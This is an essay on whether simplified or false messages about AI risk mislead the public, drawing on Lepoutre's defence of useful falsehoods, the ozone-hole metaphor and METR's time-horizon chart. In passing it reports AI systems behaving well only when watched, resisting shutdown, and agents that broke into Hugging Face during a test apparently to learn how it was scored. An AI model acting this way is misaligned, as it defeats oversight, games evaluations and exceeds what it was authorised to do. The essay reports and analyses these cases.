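### Harm from half an argument

Some people who work on AI risk also distrust messages without a follow-up. They worry less about lying than about what people do after hearing half of an argument.

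Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and writes about AI risk, imagines somebody trying to persuade a friend that AI could become extremely powerful within their lifetimes and that building it carelessly could be dangerous. The friend won't care about the danger until he believes in the power, so the speaker starts with the power. But the power is also easier to understand. The friend accepts it, misses the danger, and rushes to help people or countries he likes build powerful AI first.

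Everything the friend heard could be true, yet the friend has done the opposite of what the speaker hoped. Omissions may therefore need a follow-up as much as distortions do. Here the speaker left out that an AI system could turn on the people who built it, in which case building it first wouldn't protect them. Karnofsky wants people to spread that idea because it gives a reason to slow down.

He says he has seen this happen in several significant cases but shouldn't give specifics, so outsiders can't check how often it happens. He particularly worries about governments and national security officials, who he thinks are preoccupied with staying ahead of other countries.

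Karnofsky is also wary of messages that call AI dangerous without explaining how. Suppose that early systems misbehave in obvious ways and people become alarmed. Developers then train the systems until the incidents mostly stop, and the public concludes that the problem is over. Karnofsky fears that the training might have produced systems that behave well only when misbehaviour would be caught. The quiet period would reassure someone who had learned only that "AI misbehaves", while someone who knew that an AI system might hide its behaviour would want to know how the developers had checked.

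He wants communicators to help listeners understand enough to hold a reasonable position in a detailed back-and-forth. He prefers repeated communication with people who already know the speaker to "viral blasts", which is close to a teacher's relationship with a class. He likes simple analogies that keep the important parts of the argument, but hardly any thirty-second advert would meet his standard on its own.

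The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Models of Community Building* raises a more general version of the same worry about effective altruism as a whole. "Fidelity" is how well a way of spreading ideas preserves their detail and nuance. *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, a post that explains the model, compares low-fidelity methods to the game of telephone, in which a whispered message becomes quite different as it passes from player to player. The four criteria for a method are how many ideas it can carry, how deeply it can explore them, how much useful feedback it allows, and whether people in that setting are likely to change their minds. A heated political argument on Twitter does badly on all four, while a long personal conversation does well.

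The main example is "earning to give", the idea that some people can do more good by taking a well-paid job and donating much of their income than by working for a charity. The full argument depends partly on who would otherwise have taken the job and what the person is unusually good at. One supporter wrote a 15-page philosophy paper on it, and another wrote a 100-page master's thesis. After they and other promoters gave the media a simple version, headlines included "Join Wall Street. Save the world." Readers could easily conclude that effective altruists thought everyone should become a banker.

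*The fidelity model of spreading ideas* acknowledges that the articles probably reached vastly more people than the paper did, and that the promoters had hoped this would justify some distortion. It doesn't measure how many readers got the wrong idea or how many later learned the full argument, so the example can't settle whether the promoters were mistaken. It also raises the possibility that a bad first impression puts people off for good, including some who would have liked the ideas if they had understood them. A later lesson wouldn't help these people, because they would already have decided not to listen. The Centre for Effective Altruism concluded that it should lean away from mass media and towards research pieces and in-person meetings, where people can ask questions.

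A reply, *Why we're getting the fidelity model wrong*, accepts most of this but disagrees with people who conclude that they should stay off social media. Its author has used social media for political and social causes for more than six years, and agrees that conversations, books and podcasts should come first. But the author argues that if careful people stay off social media, others will describe their ideas for them. The author compares this to meeting someone who has already formed a picture of an "almost you" from what a mutual acquaintance told them.

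The reply is an unfinished draft based on experience, with no data on audiences, but its point seems right and applies to AI risk too. A voter who never hears from careful researchers may still hear about AI from films, companies and politicians. That is a good reason for researchers to post short messages where voters will see them, with links to longer ones, but it doesn't justify posting false ones.

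## The case for useful falsehoods that stay uncorrected

Lepoutre rejects the comparison with schools, but he still thinks experts may sometimes tell the public something false and never correct it. He bases his argument on what people understand once they believe the falsehood, so it requires neither a later lesson nor an audience that knows it is hearing a simplification. If he is right, a campaigner would not need the classroom analogy.

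He builds on two other philosophers. Catherine Elgin uses the term "felicitous falsehood" for an inaccurate representation that still helps people understand something. Models of the Solar System, for example, often represent planets as points with mass but no size, which makes it easier to see the forces that govern their movement. But Elgin is mostly describing scientists, who know their models are false.

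Stephen John extended the argument from scientists to the public in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), which uses climate science to argue that scientists have no basic obligation to be sincere, honest, open or transparent with non-experts. He compares openness about how scientists work to openness about how sausage factories work, which doesn't necessarily increase sausage sales. He would replace these duties with a ban on "wishful speaking", which, by analogy with wishful thinking, presumably means saying whatever is convenient for people to believe. Figdor, in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication* (2023), and Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, reject his view. Lepoutre is sympathetic, but thinks John didn't explain how people learn from a falsehood or when it is permissible to use one.

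### How a falsehood can teach

Lepoutre describes three mechanisms. The first is simplification, which removes detail that hides the main point. His example is a picture of the whole Earth in one colour, which represents the average temperature at a given date. The picture is wrong about the many regions that are hotter or colder than average, but it makes the overall rise easy to see.

The second is exaggeration, which makes people notice something they would otherwise miss. The third is familiarity. A story about climate research needs heroes and an obstacle, so a writer might play up one or two scientists and an obstructive company, and leave out most of the peer review. Metaphors also make things familiar. The greenhouse metaphor conveys that the Earth traps heat, but it leaves out how the oceans move that heat and suggests that warming happens much faster than it does.

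Lepoutre argues that a simplified model can help a physicist even if she doesn't know where it is wrong. A picture makes something easier to see by removing or enlarging parts of it, and this works whether or not the viewer realises. That seems right about what a viewer first learns, but it is less convincing about what she then infers. Someone who knows that planets aren't really points won't use a model that treats them as points to work out how long a day lasts on Mars, but someone who takes the model literally has no reason not to.

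Lepoutre accepts that anyone who believes the falsehood is wrong about something, so his first condition is that they should gain more understanding than they lose. One way to compare the gain and the loss is by how much the truth they learn explains and how much the truth they miss explains. The severe depletion of the ozone layer helps explain increased risks of skin cancer and falling numbers of phytoplankton (microscopic organisms that feed much of the ocean), while the fact that the layer has thinned rather than acquired a literal hole explains very little. On this view, people who know the layer is badly depleted but think it has a literal hole have gained on balance.

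His second condition is that no honest message would teach as much. He thinks an honest message is more likely to fall short when:

- the subject is complex
- the public knows little about it, or has it wrong
- a decision is pressing, so there is little time to explain
- other influential speakers are spreading misunderstanding

Lepoutre restricts his defence to circumstances like these, though he thinks they are common. He also requires outside bodies to hold the speakers to account, so that scientists aren't the only judges of whether they have met the other conditions.

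### The ozone hole

The ozone layer absorbs much of the Sun's ultraviolet radiation. In 1985, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen sharply. They made their case with graphs. *A visual history of the ozone hole* (Grevsmühl, 2017) quotes Farman recalling that the point was to be concise and include enough sensible graphs.

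NASA's *World of Change* explains that there was never a place without ozone. Scientists use "hole" for the area where ozone drops below 220 Dobson units, which measure the total amount overhead. NASA gives the lowest reading as 194 units in 1979 and 100 in 2008. At ground level, all the ozone above that spot in 2008 would have formed a layer one millimetre thick, compared with 2.2 millimetres at the threshold. The loss was severe, but nearly half of the threshold amount remained.

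Lepoutre takes the story of the word "hole" from the historian Grevsmühl. A referee objected to it in the title of an early paper by Richard Stolarski and his colleagues, who changed it to "decrease". "Hole" caught on anyway, with help from a NASA satellite image. The image showed each wide band of readings in a single colour, so ozone that thinned gradually towards the pole appeared to stop at an edge. In *The Creation of Global Imaginaries*, Grevsmühl describes how NASA's contour maps also turned a local loss of ozone into a global risk. Lepoutre thinks the image combines all three mechanisms, because it simplifies the readings, exaggerates the contrast and gives people the familiar idea of a hole in a shield. That idea reminded the sociologist Sheldon Ungar of the shields on the Starship Enterprise.

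In 1987, governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to ban the chemicals responsible for ozone loss, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). According to NASA's *Antarctic Ozone Hole Maximum Area, 1979-2025*, global ozone levels have been relatively stable since the mid-1990s. Scientists had warned about ozone loss since 1974, and the United States banned most CFC aerosol sprays in 1978, seven years before the ozone hole was reported. These dates complicate the view, which Lepoutre partly holds, that the picture of a hole led to the treaty's success.

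Governments adopted the protocol in September 1987. According to Schröder's *How is the hole in the ozone layer?*, the German public first truly grasped the danger that November, when *Der Spiegel* ran a cover showing a gaping black hole in a blue sky. In Germany, at least, the most vivid version of the picture came after the treaty, though it may still have helped governments to ratify the treaty and tighten it later.

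The picture may also have done harm that nobody could have foreseen in 1985. American surveys have since found that many people think the ozone hole causes global warming. Someone who imagines a literal hole can easily think it lets in extra heat, whereas the main cause of warming is that greenhouse gases trap heat on its way out. The surveys don't prove that the word "hole" caused this confusion. CFCs are also greenhouse gases, so the two problems are connected, and people may have confused them because they heard about both at around the same time. But if the word did contribute, a mistake that hardly mattered for understanding ozone loss made the next environmental problem harder to understand. Lepoutre's comparison would leave out this harm if it covered only the subject the speaker had in mind.

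It isn't clear that anybody deceived the public about ozone. Lepoutre calls the history ambiguous, because atmospheric scientists knew that "hole" was a metaphor and often put it in quotation marks, though the metaphor became less obvious in public debate. For a clear case of deception, he has to imagine scientists who say the hole is literal because they think people won't worry about a thinning layer. Those scientists would probably be mistaken. A reader who learns from NASA that the hole isn't literal still knows that the shield is dangerously weak, so the correction takes almost nothing away from the message. "Hole" is a good metaphor, but it gives little support to the claim that some falsehoods have to stay uncorrected to be useful.

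### Consensus statements that hide disagreement

Statements of scientific consensus on climate change fit Lepoutre's argument better. The public vastly underestimates how far climate scientists agree, and many people take any disagreement among scientists as a sign of bad science. Some expert panels therefore mask their disagreements. Suppose, to add invented numbers to Lepoutre's example, that nine members of a panel expect the sea to rise by about 60 centimetres and the tenth expects 150. The tenth agrees to keep quiet, and the panel gives its position as about 60 centimetres. Nobody has said that all ten agree, but the panel expects readers to think so.

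Lepoutre thinks readers overestimate how united the panel was, and that this false belief leads them to a true one, that the evidence for the estimate is strong. He draws on John's point that dissenters often let a claim stand because they accept that it meets a high standard of evidence.

Here the benefit does depend on the false belief. If the panel revealed a week later that one member had dissented, readers who distrust disagreement would lose confidence in the estimate. Pupils still know about the nucleus and the energy levels after a physics teacher corrects the planetary model of the atom, but these readers might retain nothing from the lesson, and could end up worse off than before if they resented the panel's silence.

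Whether the readers gain depends on what they have to decide. Someone who only wants to know if climate science is credible may well be better informed, but an engineer designing a sea wall would very much want to know about the 150 centimetres.

The honest alternative is to report the disagreement and explain that good scientists often disagree. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk recommends something like this, and wants ordinary citizens to deliberate about scientific findings. Lepoutre replies that even philosophers still argue about when disagreement should lower our confidence. Schools also tend to celebrate scientists such as Galileo who stood against the mainstream, and people who deny climate change will exploit any dissent. He does ask panels not to worsen the public's misconception. They should say that consensus is one sign of strong evidence, and avoid saying that all good science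 involves it.

This reply works best for a single sentence in a hostile newspaper. A panel's full report may run to hundreds of pages, so it has room to include the tenth member's view.

Experts can also be wrong about what the public can handle. Moore (2018), replying to John, recalls a 1961 survey suggesting that 90% of doctors would choose not to tell patients they had cancer. One reason they gave was that patients might kill themselves, a fear they couldn't substantiate. Within about twenty years, most American doctors had changed their minds and were telling their patients. The doctors of 1961 would probably have said that they had no honest option, and they could have meant it.

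### The objections from honesty

Lepoutre's main opponents think scientists and officials should always, or almost always, be honest. The physician Vinay Prasad says scientists must always tell the public the scientific truth, and Pamuk thinks they should avoid all lies, including noble ones. Both were criticising Anthony Fauci, a senior American health official, for what he told the public about Covid. Lepoutre also has qualms about how Fauci played down masks. The philosopher Samuel Director accepts that a dishonest statement by an official could in principle be permissible, but thinks the right conditions are "exceedingly rare". Lepoutre agrees that there is a presumption in favour of honesty, but disagrees about how often other considerations outweigh it.

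One objection is that deception damages autonomy. A deceived person may choose badly by her own standards, and the deceiver may be using her for his own ends. Lepoutre answers that an educational falsehood can instead strengthen autonomy. Someone who learns from such a falsehood that climate change is real can act on her own values, whether those lead her to cut her emissions or to support geoengineering. He adds that a patient could reasonably agree in advance to let her doctor tell her something false if believing it would help her make a more informed decision.

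But he admits that the public can't examine the claim knowing it is false, so the speaker has still bypassed their reasoning. He thinks the benefits can outweigh this. His reply is mainly conceptual and needs little survey evidence, but its strength depends on whether people end up understanding more.

Lepoutre acknowledges that the evidence for his replies about trust is weaker. Pamuk and Prasad warn that people who discover a deception will stop believing scientists. Lepoutre thinks this depends on why the scientists deceived them. We forgive a friend who lied to keep a birthday surprise secret, but not one who lied to steal our savings, and people might also forgive a scientist who was trying to inform them. He concedes that hostile media could persuade the public that the scientist's motive was worse.

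He also argues that honesty has its own risks, because admitting disagreement can lower trust too. *Lying increases trust in science* makes a similar argument about openness about bad news, but its preferred solution is to teach people that science isn't infallible. Lepoutre accepts that existing studies don't distinguish hostile settings from friendly ones, or educational falsehoods from other kinds, finely enough to show which policy does more damage.

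His remaining evidence is that trust in scientists is still quite high, even though panels have masked disagreement for years, often under attack from hostile media. He calls this evidence tentative, and it may be weaker than that, because most people have probably never heard of the practice. If so, high trust shows only that deception does little damage while it goes unnoticed. Pamuk and Prasad are worried about what happens when people notice.

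Director also doubts that real officials can be trusted to lie only when they should. Lepoutre answers that democracies already tolerate some secrecy. Many political theorists accept private policy discussions among legislators if there are safeguards, and he suggests similar ones for scientists. A panel could include people with diverse values. A committee of scientifically literate advisers, or of randomly chosen citizens with some training, could compare the panel's public statements with its findings and publicly report abuses.

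He offers these proposals tentatively, and the comparison with private deliberation isn't very close. Everyone can read the law that legislators pass after deliberating in private, but a panel that says something false misleads people in its public statement. Also, if people knew that the committee sometimes let scientists say false things for the public's benefit, they would have a reason to discount everything the panel said, including what was true.

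### Whether the defence reaches campaigns

Lepoutre wrote his defence of educational falsehoods for scientists who mainly want to inform. He takes no position on whether they may also be advocates, but he adds in a footnote that if advocacy is sometimes permissible, it is much easier to justify when it moves people by improving their understanding. He also distinguishes educational falsehoods from "spin", in which speakers choose what to say for self-interested, promotional reasons. An advocate can serve a cause without serving herself, so the defence could cover some AI risk campaigns, though not one that chose its claims because they brought in donations.

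The requirement to serve the audience's values is harder to meet, because people would accept different risks to get the benefits of AI. Someone with a degenerative disease might want research to go ahead if the chance of catastrophe were one in a thousand, but to stop if it were one in five. If the true figure were close to one in a thousand and she believed an advert that put it at one in five, she would oppose research that she ought to support by her own standards. The exaggeration can't educate her, because she needs to know the probability to decide.

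A campaign that copied the climate panels by announcing that experts agree advanced AI will probably destroy us would also give viewers false beliefs about both the experts and the strength of the evidence. With climate change, dissenters are few and the evidence is strong, so a false belief in unanimity can lead people to a true belief about the evidence. AI researchers disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is, and they have no evidence comparable to a century of temperature records to settle the question.

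The advert that says AI "wants to stay alive" has a different flaw, which is that it gives the wrong reason why an AI system might resist being switched off. On Lepoutre's measure of importance, this is a serious loss, because the reason explains which systems are likely to resist and when. The ozone "hole" is a less serious error, because people who believe in it are wrong about how much ozone is left but still know why they need sun cream.

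Campaigners can make a partial case that they meet his second condition. Most people know little about how AI systems work, and companies with a lot of money at stake have a large say in the debate. The subject is also complicated, though the plain-language pitches suggest that a few true sentences can convey much of it. Urgency is harder to invoke because how soon dangerous AI might arrive is part of what campaigners are trying to prove, and if they are wrong about the date, they will also be wrong about whether they have time to be honest.

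No committee of the sort Lepoutre proposes holds campaigns accountable for their AI risk adverts. A campaign could get some of the benefit by showing its drafts to researchers who think the danger is small, because they would probably ask it to remove the false parts.

### Falsehoods that mobilise people

A campaigner might do better to rely on Lepoutre's separate defence of falsehoods that get people to act. *Mobilizing falsehoods* (Lepoutre 2024) begins with an 1852 speech by Frederick Douglass, a former slave and abolitionist. Douglass told his listeners that the American Founders had not accepted slavery as final, though he knew most of the Founders had owned slaves. He wanted to shame his listeners, who revered the Founders, into opposing slavery.

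Lepoutre thinks deception like this can be permissible if the cause is just and weighty, the speaker doesn't vilify opponents, the good it does is proportionate to the moral cost, and other people are free to challenge what the speaker says. It also has to be necessary, in the fairly weak sense that the speaker plausibly couldn't mobilise people as effectively without it. (His 2026 book, which Lepoutre calls *Democratic Falsehoods*, extends the defence to other uses, such as countering hate speech.)

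This defence does cover issue advocacy, but AI risk is an awkward case for it. Few people now dispute that Douglass's cause was just, but reasonable people disagree about whether governments should halt AI development. A campaigner who lies because she thinks her cause is just has decided that question for her audience. Lepoutre also thinks it is easiest to justify deceiving people who are complicit in an injustice, and hardest to justify deceiving its victims. If the campaigner is right about the danger, most of her audience are potential victims, although unlike the victims he discusses, they haven't yet been harmed.

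He is more comfortable with falsehoods that come true because people believe them. A campaigner who says an AI treaty is within reach, when it isn't yet, may attract enough supporters to bring it within reach. The claim that AI systems have a survival instinct is not of this kind, because people believing it won't make it true.

Another abolitionist, William Lloyd Garrison, contradicted Douglass's version by publicly condemning the Founders for tolerating slavery. Lepoutre thinks many of Douglass's listeners could have heard this correction and kept their beliefs, because people tend to hold on to beliefs longer than the evidence warrants. Critics would still do some good, since people usually give up gross falsehoods, and a speaker who expects a challenge has a reason to stay fairly close to the truth.

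This defence requires criticism that is strong enough to restrain the speaker but too weak to change the listeners' minds. Some political arguments may meet that condition, but a campaigner can't arrange it in advance. The defence also relies partly on people reasoning badly, which is uncomfortable for a campaigner who hopes the same people will later think carefully about AI policy.

### Campaigners who say honesty works

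Some AI campaigners think they don't need falsehoods. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, says many people at other organisations agree with it in private but give the public a watered-down message. It thinks audiences know when someone is manipulating them, and that only the full message will motivate measures as drastic as the ones it wants. Nate Soares, its president, made a similar argument in a 2025 essay, "A case for courage". Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, co-founders of the AI company Conjecture who have also worked with the campaign group ControlAI, argue that politicians, their advisers and ordinary people don't want to die either, and can understand the real argument.

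Their evidence is mostly their own experience. A politician who agrees to a meeting about AI risk may be easier to persuade than one who doesn't, and the meetings that went well are probably easier to remember. They are also objecting mainly to people who make the danger sound smaller than they believe it is. A speaker who follows their advice will be sincere but could still be overconfident, and sincerity isn't much protection for an audience if the speaker has the odds wrong. (A sincere mistake isn't an intentional falsehood, so Lepoutre's defence wouldn't apply to it.)

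One sympathetic critic doubts that campaigners are as open as they think. The critic suspects that they avoid the question of what ultimate goals a superintelligent system should be given, because it is hard to explain and distracts from the case for a halt. Outsiders who notice the omission often assume a sinister motive. If that is right, even leaving something out can make people trust a campaign somewhat less.

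But if the campaigners are right that honest messages persuade people, whether a lie is unnecessary still depends on which of Lepoutre's defences the liar is using. Imagine that 100 people watch an honest advert. Afterwards, 30 understand why an AI system might resist being switched off, and 10 sign a petition. Of another 100 people who watch a distorted advert, 15 understand and 20 sign.

Lepoutre's defence of educational falsehoods can't justify the distorted advert, because its viewers understand less. His defence of mobilising falsehoods might, since the distorted advert gets twice as many signatures as the honest one and so passes the weak test of necessity. The campaigner would still have to show that ten extra signatures were worth deceiving 100 people. If the honest advert had also brought in 20 signatures, neither defence would justify the lie.

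## Do simplified AI risk messages leave something out or say something false?

Missing the later lesson does the most harm when that lesson would have corrected a false claim rather than added detail. People who only ever hear that the Moon causes the tides have an incomplete idea, but hearing only that AI "wants to stay alive" leaves them with a wrong one. So it matters whether the simplified messages people send about AI are incomplete or false.

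### Five criteria for a harmless simplification

Kastens and Chayes give five criteria for the simplifications that do pupils the least harm. They prefer omissions, avoid anything a later teacher must unteach, and want a master plan. They also say that no pupil should be able to spot a contradiction the teacher can't explain, and that the teacher should know the fuller truth and choose the simplification on purpose.

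Chayes spotted a contradiction when her teacher showed her a prism and said that raindrops work the same way. If one prism makes one rainbow, she wondered why countless raindrops make only one. Each drop sends different colours in different directions, so an observer sees only one colour from each drop, and the drops together form the bow. A campaign has the same problem if it says that AI can do two days' work and a viewer then sees a chatbot fail at something trivial. Both can be true, but a viewer who hasn't heard why may decide that the campaign made its claim up.

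The criterion about the teacher's knowledge excludes people who merely repeat a claim. A commenter on the post recalled a fourth-grade teacher who said lightning comes from two clouds bumping together. That teacher probably wasn't simplifying anything. A campaigner who repeats a statistic without understanding it is in a similar position, because she can't tell which details she can safely leave out.

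Not everyone accepts the rule against teaching things that must later be untaught. The education researchers Duncan and Rivet argued in 2013 that curriculum writers shouldn't avoid inaccurate "stepping stones" if research shows that they help pupils progress. Kastens was inclined to agree. But this exception depends on later lessons, so it is little use to a campaign that will reach most of its audience only once.

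### Adding or taking back

For a message to a mass audience, the criteria mostly reduce to whether the speaker, given another five minutes with the same listener, would begin by adding to the message or by correcting it.

One can apply the test by writing down the message and what the speaker would tell a well-informed friend, then checking whether they contradict each other. Small changes in wording can change the result. A reader of Kastens's second post pointed out that she could have told her class that velocity is *like* speed. A later lesson about direction would then have added to her definition instead of correcting it.

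Certainty complicates this. Suppose a campaigner says that AI will kill everyone, when she thinks it might. Her fuller account wouldn't say that everyone will survive, but it would still take back the "will", which may be what persuaded her listener to act. So it seems right to count false certainty as a distortion. (If she really is certain, she isn't simplifying.)

### "AI can now do tasks of 16 hours"

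METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, publishes a chart that has become popular well beyond the AI industry. In May 2026, METR added Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with an estimate of at least 16 hours. The newsletter article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reported this fairly carefully. It said that the model had completed "some tasks" that would take skilled people roughly that long, and that the measurement was noisy. The shorter version, that AI can now do 16-hour tasks, leaves out both qualifications.

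The 16 hours is a "time horizon". *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks against the clock, and estimates the time where it has no reliable result. It then has the AI attempt each task several times and fits a curve, which can be written as:

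p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the AI's chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, the task length at which the AI succeeds 80% of the time, is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which can be much shorter than h. In March, METR (2026) reported a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. The figures in the same post imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes.

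"Half the time" is an average across tasks, so a model may always succeed at some tasks and always fail at others of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

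The tasks are also mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are self-contained, with instructions clear enough for a computer to mark the results. In January, METR (2026) reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks done by looking at a computer screen and using the computer. If that ratio held for Mythos Preview, its 16-hour horizon would fall to between 10 and 24 minutes. In the same post, METR put the coffee-making horizon of another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, at about two minutes.

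Even for software, the number is very imprecise. METR's interval for Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. For Opus 4.6, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours and quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR calculates these intervals by redrawing the set of tasks at random many times and seeing how much the result changes. The intervals are wide because the suite had only about 230 tasks, few of them very long and none over 30 hours. METR therefore warned on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

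METR has also had to correct the chart. Until 3 March 2026, its calculation included a penalty that made every curve a little too shallow. For the strongest models, this made the curve cross 50% at longer tasks than it should have. Fixing the mistake cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, enough to turn 15 hours into 12. (METR added Mythos Preview two months later, so its 16-hour figure already includes the correction.) Anyone who had quoted an exact figure for a recent model before March probably needed to correct it, but "several hours, about half the time" would not have needed changing.

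Most listeners would probably take "AI can now do tasks of 16 hours" to mean that they could give an AI two days' work and expect to get it back finished. In that sense the claim is false rather than incomplete, because the AI fails about half the time and METR tested it on a narrow range of work. A defender could reply that "can" only means that AI has done some such tasks, which is true.

The distortion in "AI can now do tasks that take people 16 hours" is easy to avoid. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote that an earlier model could succeed "around half the time at software tasks" that would take a human engineer about five hours. The equivalent for Mythos Preview is "AI now succeeds about half the time at software tasks that take people 16 hours". A mass audience may remember only five words of any message, but this version is just five words longer than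 the simplified one, and it leaves out detail without distorting the result.

Other popular readings of the chart are harder to defend. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, said that METR tracks how long AI can work "before making mistakes", and that the time it can "stay on task" doubles about every seven months. But the horizon measures how hard a task is by how long it takes a person. When an AI completes a task, it is typically several times faster than a person, and it fails half the time on tasks at the 50% horizon.

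Saying that AI becomes twice as capable every few months would also be a distortion, because the doubling is in the length of tasks AI can complete. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly any harder for AI than tasks of about 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

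### Whether the chart itself misleads

METR's January post acknowledges that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't fully support. Its author still stands by the core results, particularly the long-run trend, and would presumably say the popular version needs some additions.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers or threaten our existence, partly because its tasks are so unrealistic. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calls the charts "badly misleading" about what AI can currently do, although he thinks the people who make them are honest and competent. He prefers data from inside AI companies.

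Some of that data suggests a much shorter horizon. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article, reports OpenAI's figures for its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). The agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Both rates are below half, even though the tasks are much shorter than 16 hours. These figures aren't directly comparable with METR's, because OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, while METR's times are for people new to a project. An experienced employee might finish a "16-hour" task in much less time.

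Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from her employer, the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for employees. Naam therefore seems right about anyone who uses the chart to describe office work. The chart can still be right about its own tasks, and the OpenAI figures also show fast progress. In March, the agents had completed only 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% of the longer ones.

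The 16-hour figure also went out of date within months. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results using longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a second-hand report, says the best models can now finish tasks that take people about a working week. The headline adds that AI "Still Fails the Judgment Test". When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff didn't consider any of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

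A campaigner still saying "16 hours" in November was therefore probably understating what the best models could do on METR's tasks, while implying too much about what they could do on other work. Faisal's headline partly corrects the second problem, because even people who read only the headline learn that AI does an important kind of work badly. It leaves out how often the AI succeeds.

### AI systems are "grown, not built"

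Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares popularised a version of this message, "grown, not crafted", in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A fuller account is that engineers design the structure of a neural network, choose the data and write a training program, which then adjusts billions of numbers inside the network to improve its output. Nobody sets those numbers by hand, and the engineers often can't explain why the finished system does what it does.

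In the phrase "grown, not built", "grown" is still fairly accurate once the details are added, since a gardener also chooses the seed and the soil without designing each leaf. "Not built" is less accurate, because companies build almost everything around the model's learned numbers. A defender would say that the phrase only contrasts AI with things like bridges, whose engineers choose every part. A critic might worry that it makes AI sound like something that happens to companies, when they make choices throughout and are responsible for them. Most listeners can probably tell that the phrase is a metaphor, so it seems fairer to say that it leaves something out than that it is false. But "grown" could also suggest a living thing, which would make the claim that AI has a survival instinct easier to believe.

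### "Rogue AI" headlines

In August 2026, a *Fortune* headline described a "rogue AI attack" on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's agents had broken into the company's systems in July, during a cybersecurity test. METR said that month that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored.

Whether the headline leaves something out or says something false depends on what readers take "rogue" to mean. If they take it to mean that the agents did something nobody had authorised, the headline is accurate and METR's account only adds to it. If they think the agents had turned against people, which films have probably made the more familiar meaning, the headline has given them a false belief. "AI agents broke into a company during a test" would avoid the ambiguity and still be alarming.

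The Russian article on OpenAI's figures contains a clearer distortion. It says in passing that Hugging Face's own agents hacked the platform. Correcting it requires retracting that claim and naming a different company, which matters to anyone deciding who should be held responsible for the attack.

### The superintelligence statement

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably. A short preamble said that leading AI companies aimed to build superintelligence and listed concerns ranging from lost jobs to human extinction.

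A demand can't be true or false in the way a claim about electrons can, so the test applies only to what the statement says or implies about the world. The preamble truthfully reports that people have these concerns, but doesn't say how likely each outcome is. The statement also leaves out who would decide that scientists agreed, how governments would enforce a ban, and where ordinary AI research would have to stop. Supplying these details would add to the statement without contradicting it. Someone can sincerely call for a policy before working out how to enforce it, which answers an opponent who might object that the statement implies a ban is workable.

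A short summary can easily leave out the conditions, though. Someone who hears only "Scientists call for a ban on superintelligence" may think the signatories wanted a permanent ban.

### A four-sentence pitch

The pitch in *KISS AI Safety* mixes omissions and distortions, so it is easier to classify one sentence at a time.

| Claim in the pitch | What a fuller account would say | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
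| Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars trying to build machines smarter than us | Much of the money goes on data centres and chips, which also run today's products | Add |
| Nobody understands how these machines work | Engineers understand the training and some of what happens inside, but can't explain much of the behaviour | Take back "nobody understands" |
| The evidence so far says that they lie, cheat and manipulate | They have done so in some tests and some real use, but often do what people ask | Add |
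| If that stays true, we will lose control of our future or all die | Some experts expect this, others think it unlikely, and nobody knows | Take back "will" |

The author would probably dispute the second verdict by pointing out that people say nobody understands the tax system, and listeners know that accountants do. That is a reasonable defence in conversation, but the public knows much less about AI engineers than about accountants, so some listeners may take the sentence about AI literally. "Nobody fully understands" would be more accurate and only one word longer.

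The last sentence matters more because it states the conclusion that the campaigner wants people to act on. Changing "will" to "could" would keep the pitch the same length and leave much less to correct.

### "AI is doubling the speed of AI progress"

Some messages become distorted as people pass them on. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at the company. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising at about 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025 (interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, and human researchers remained in control.

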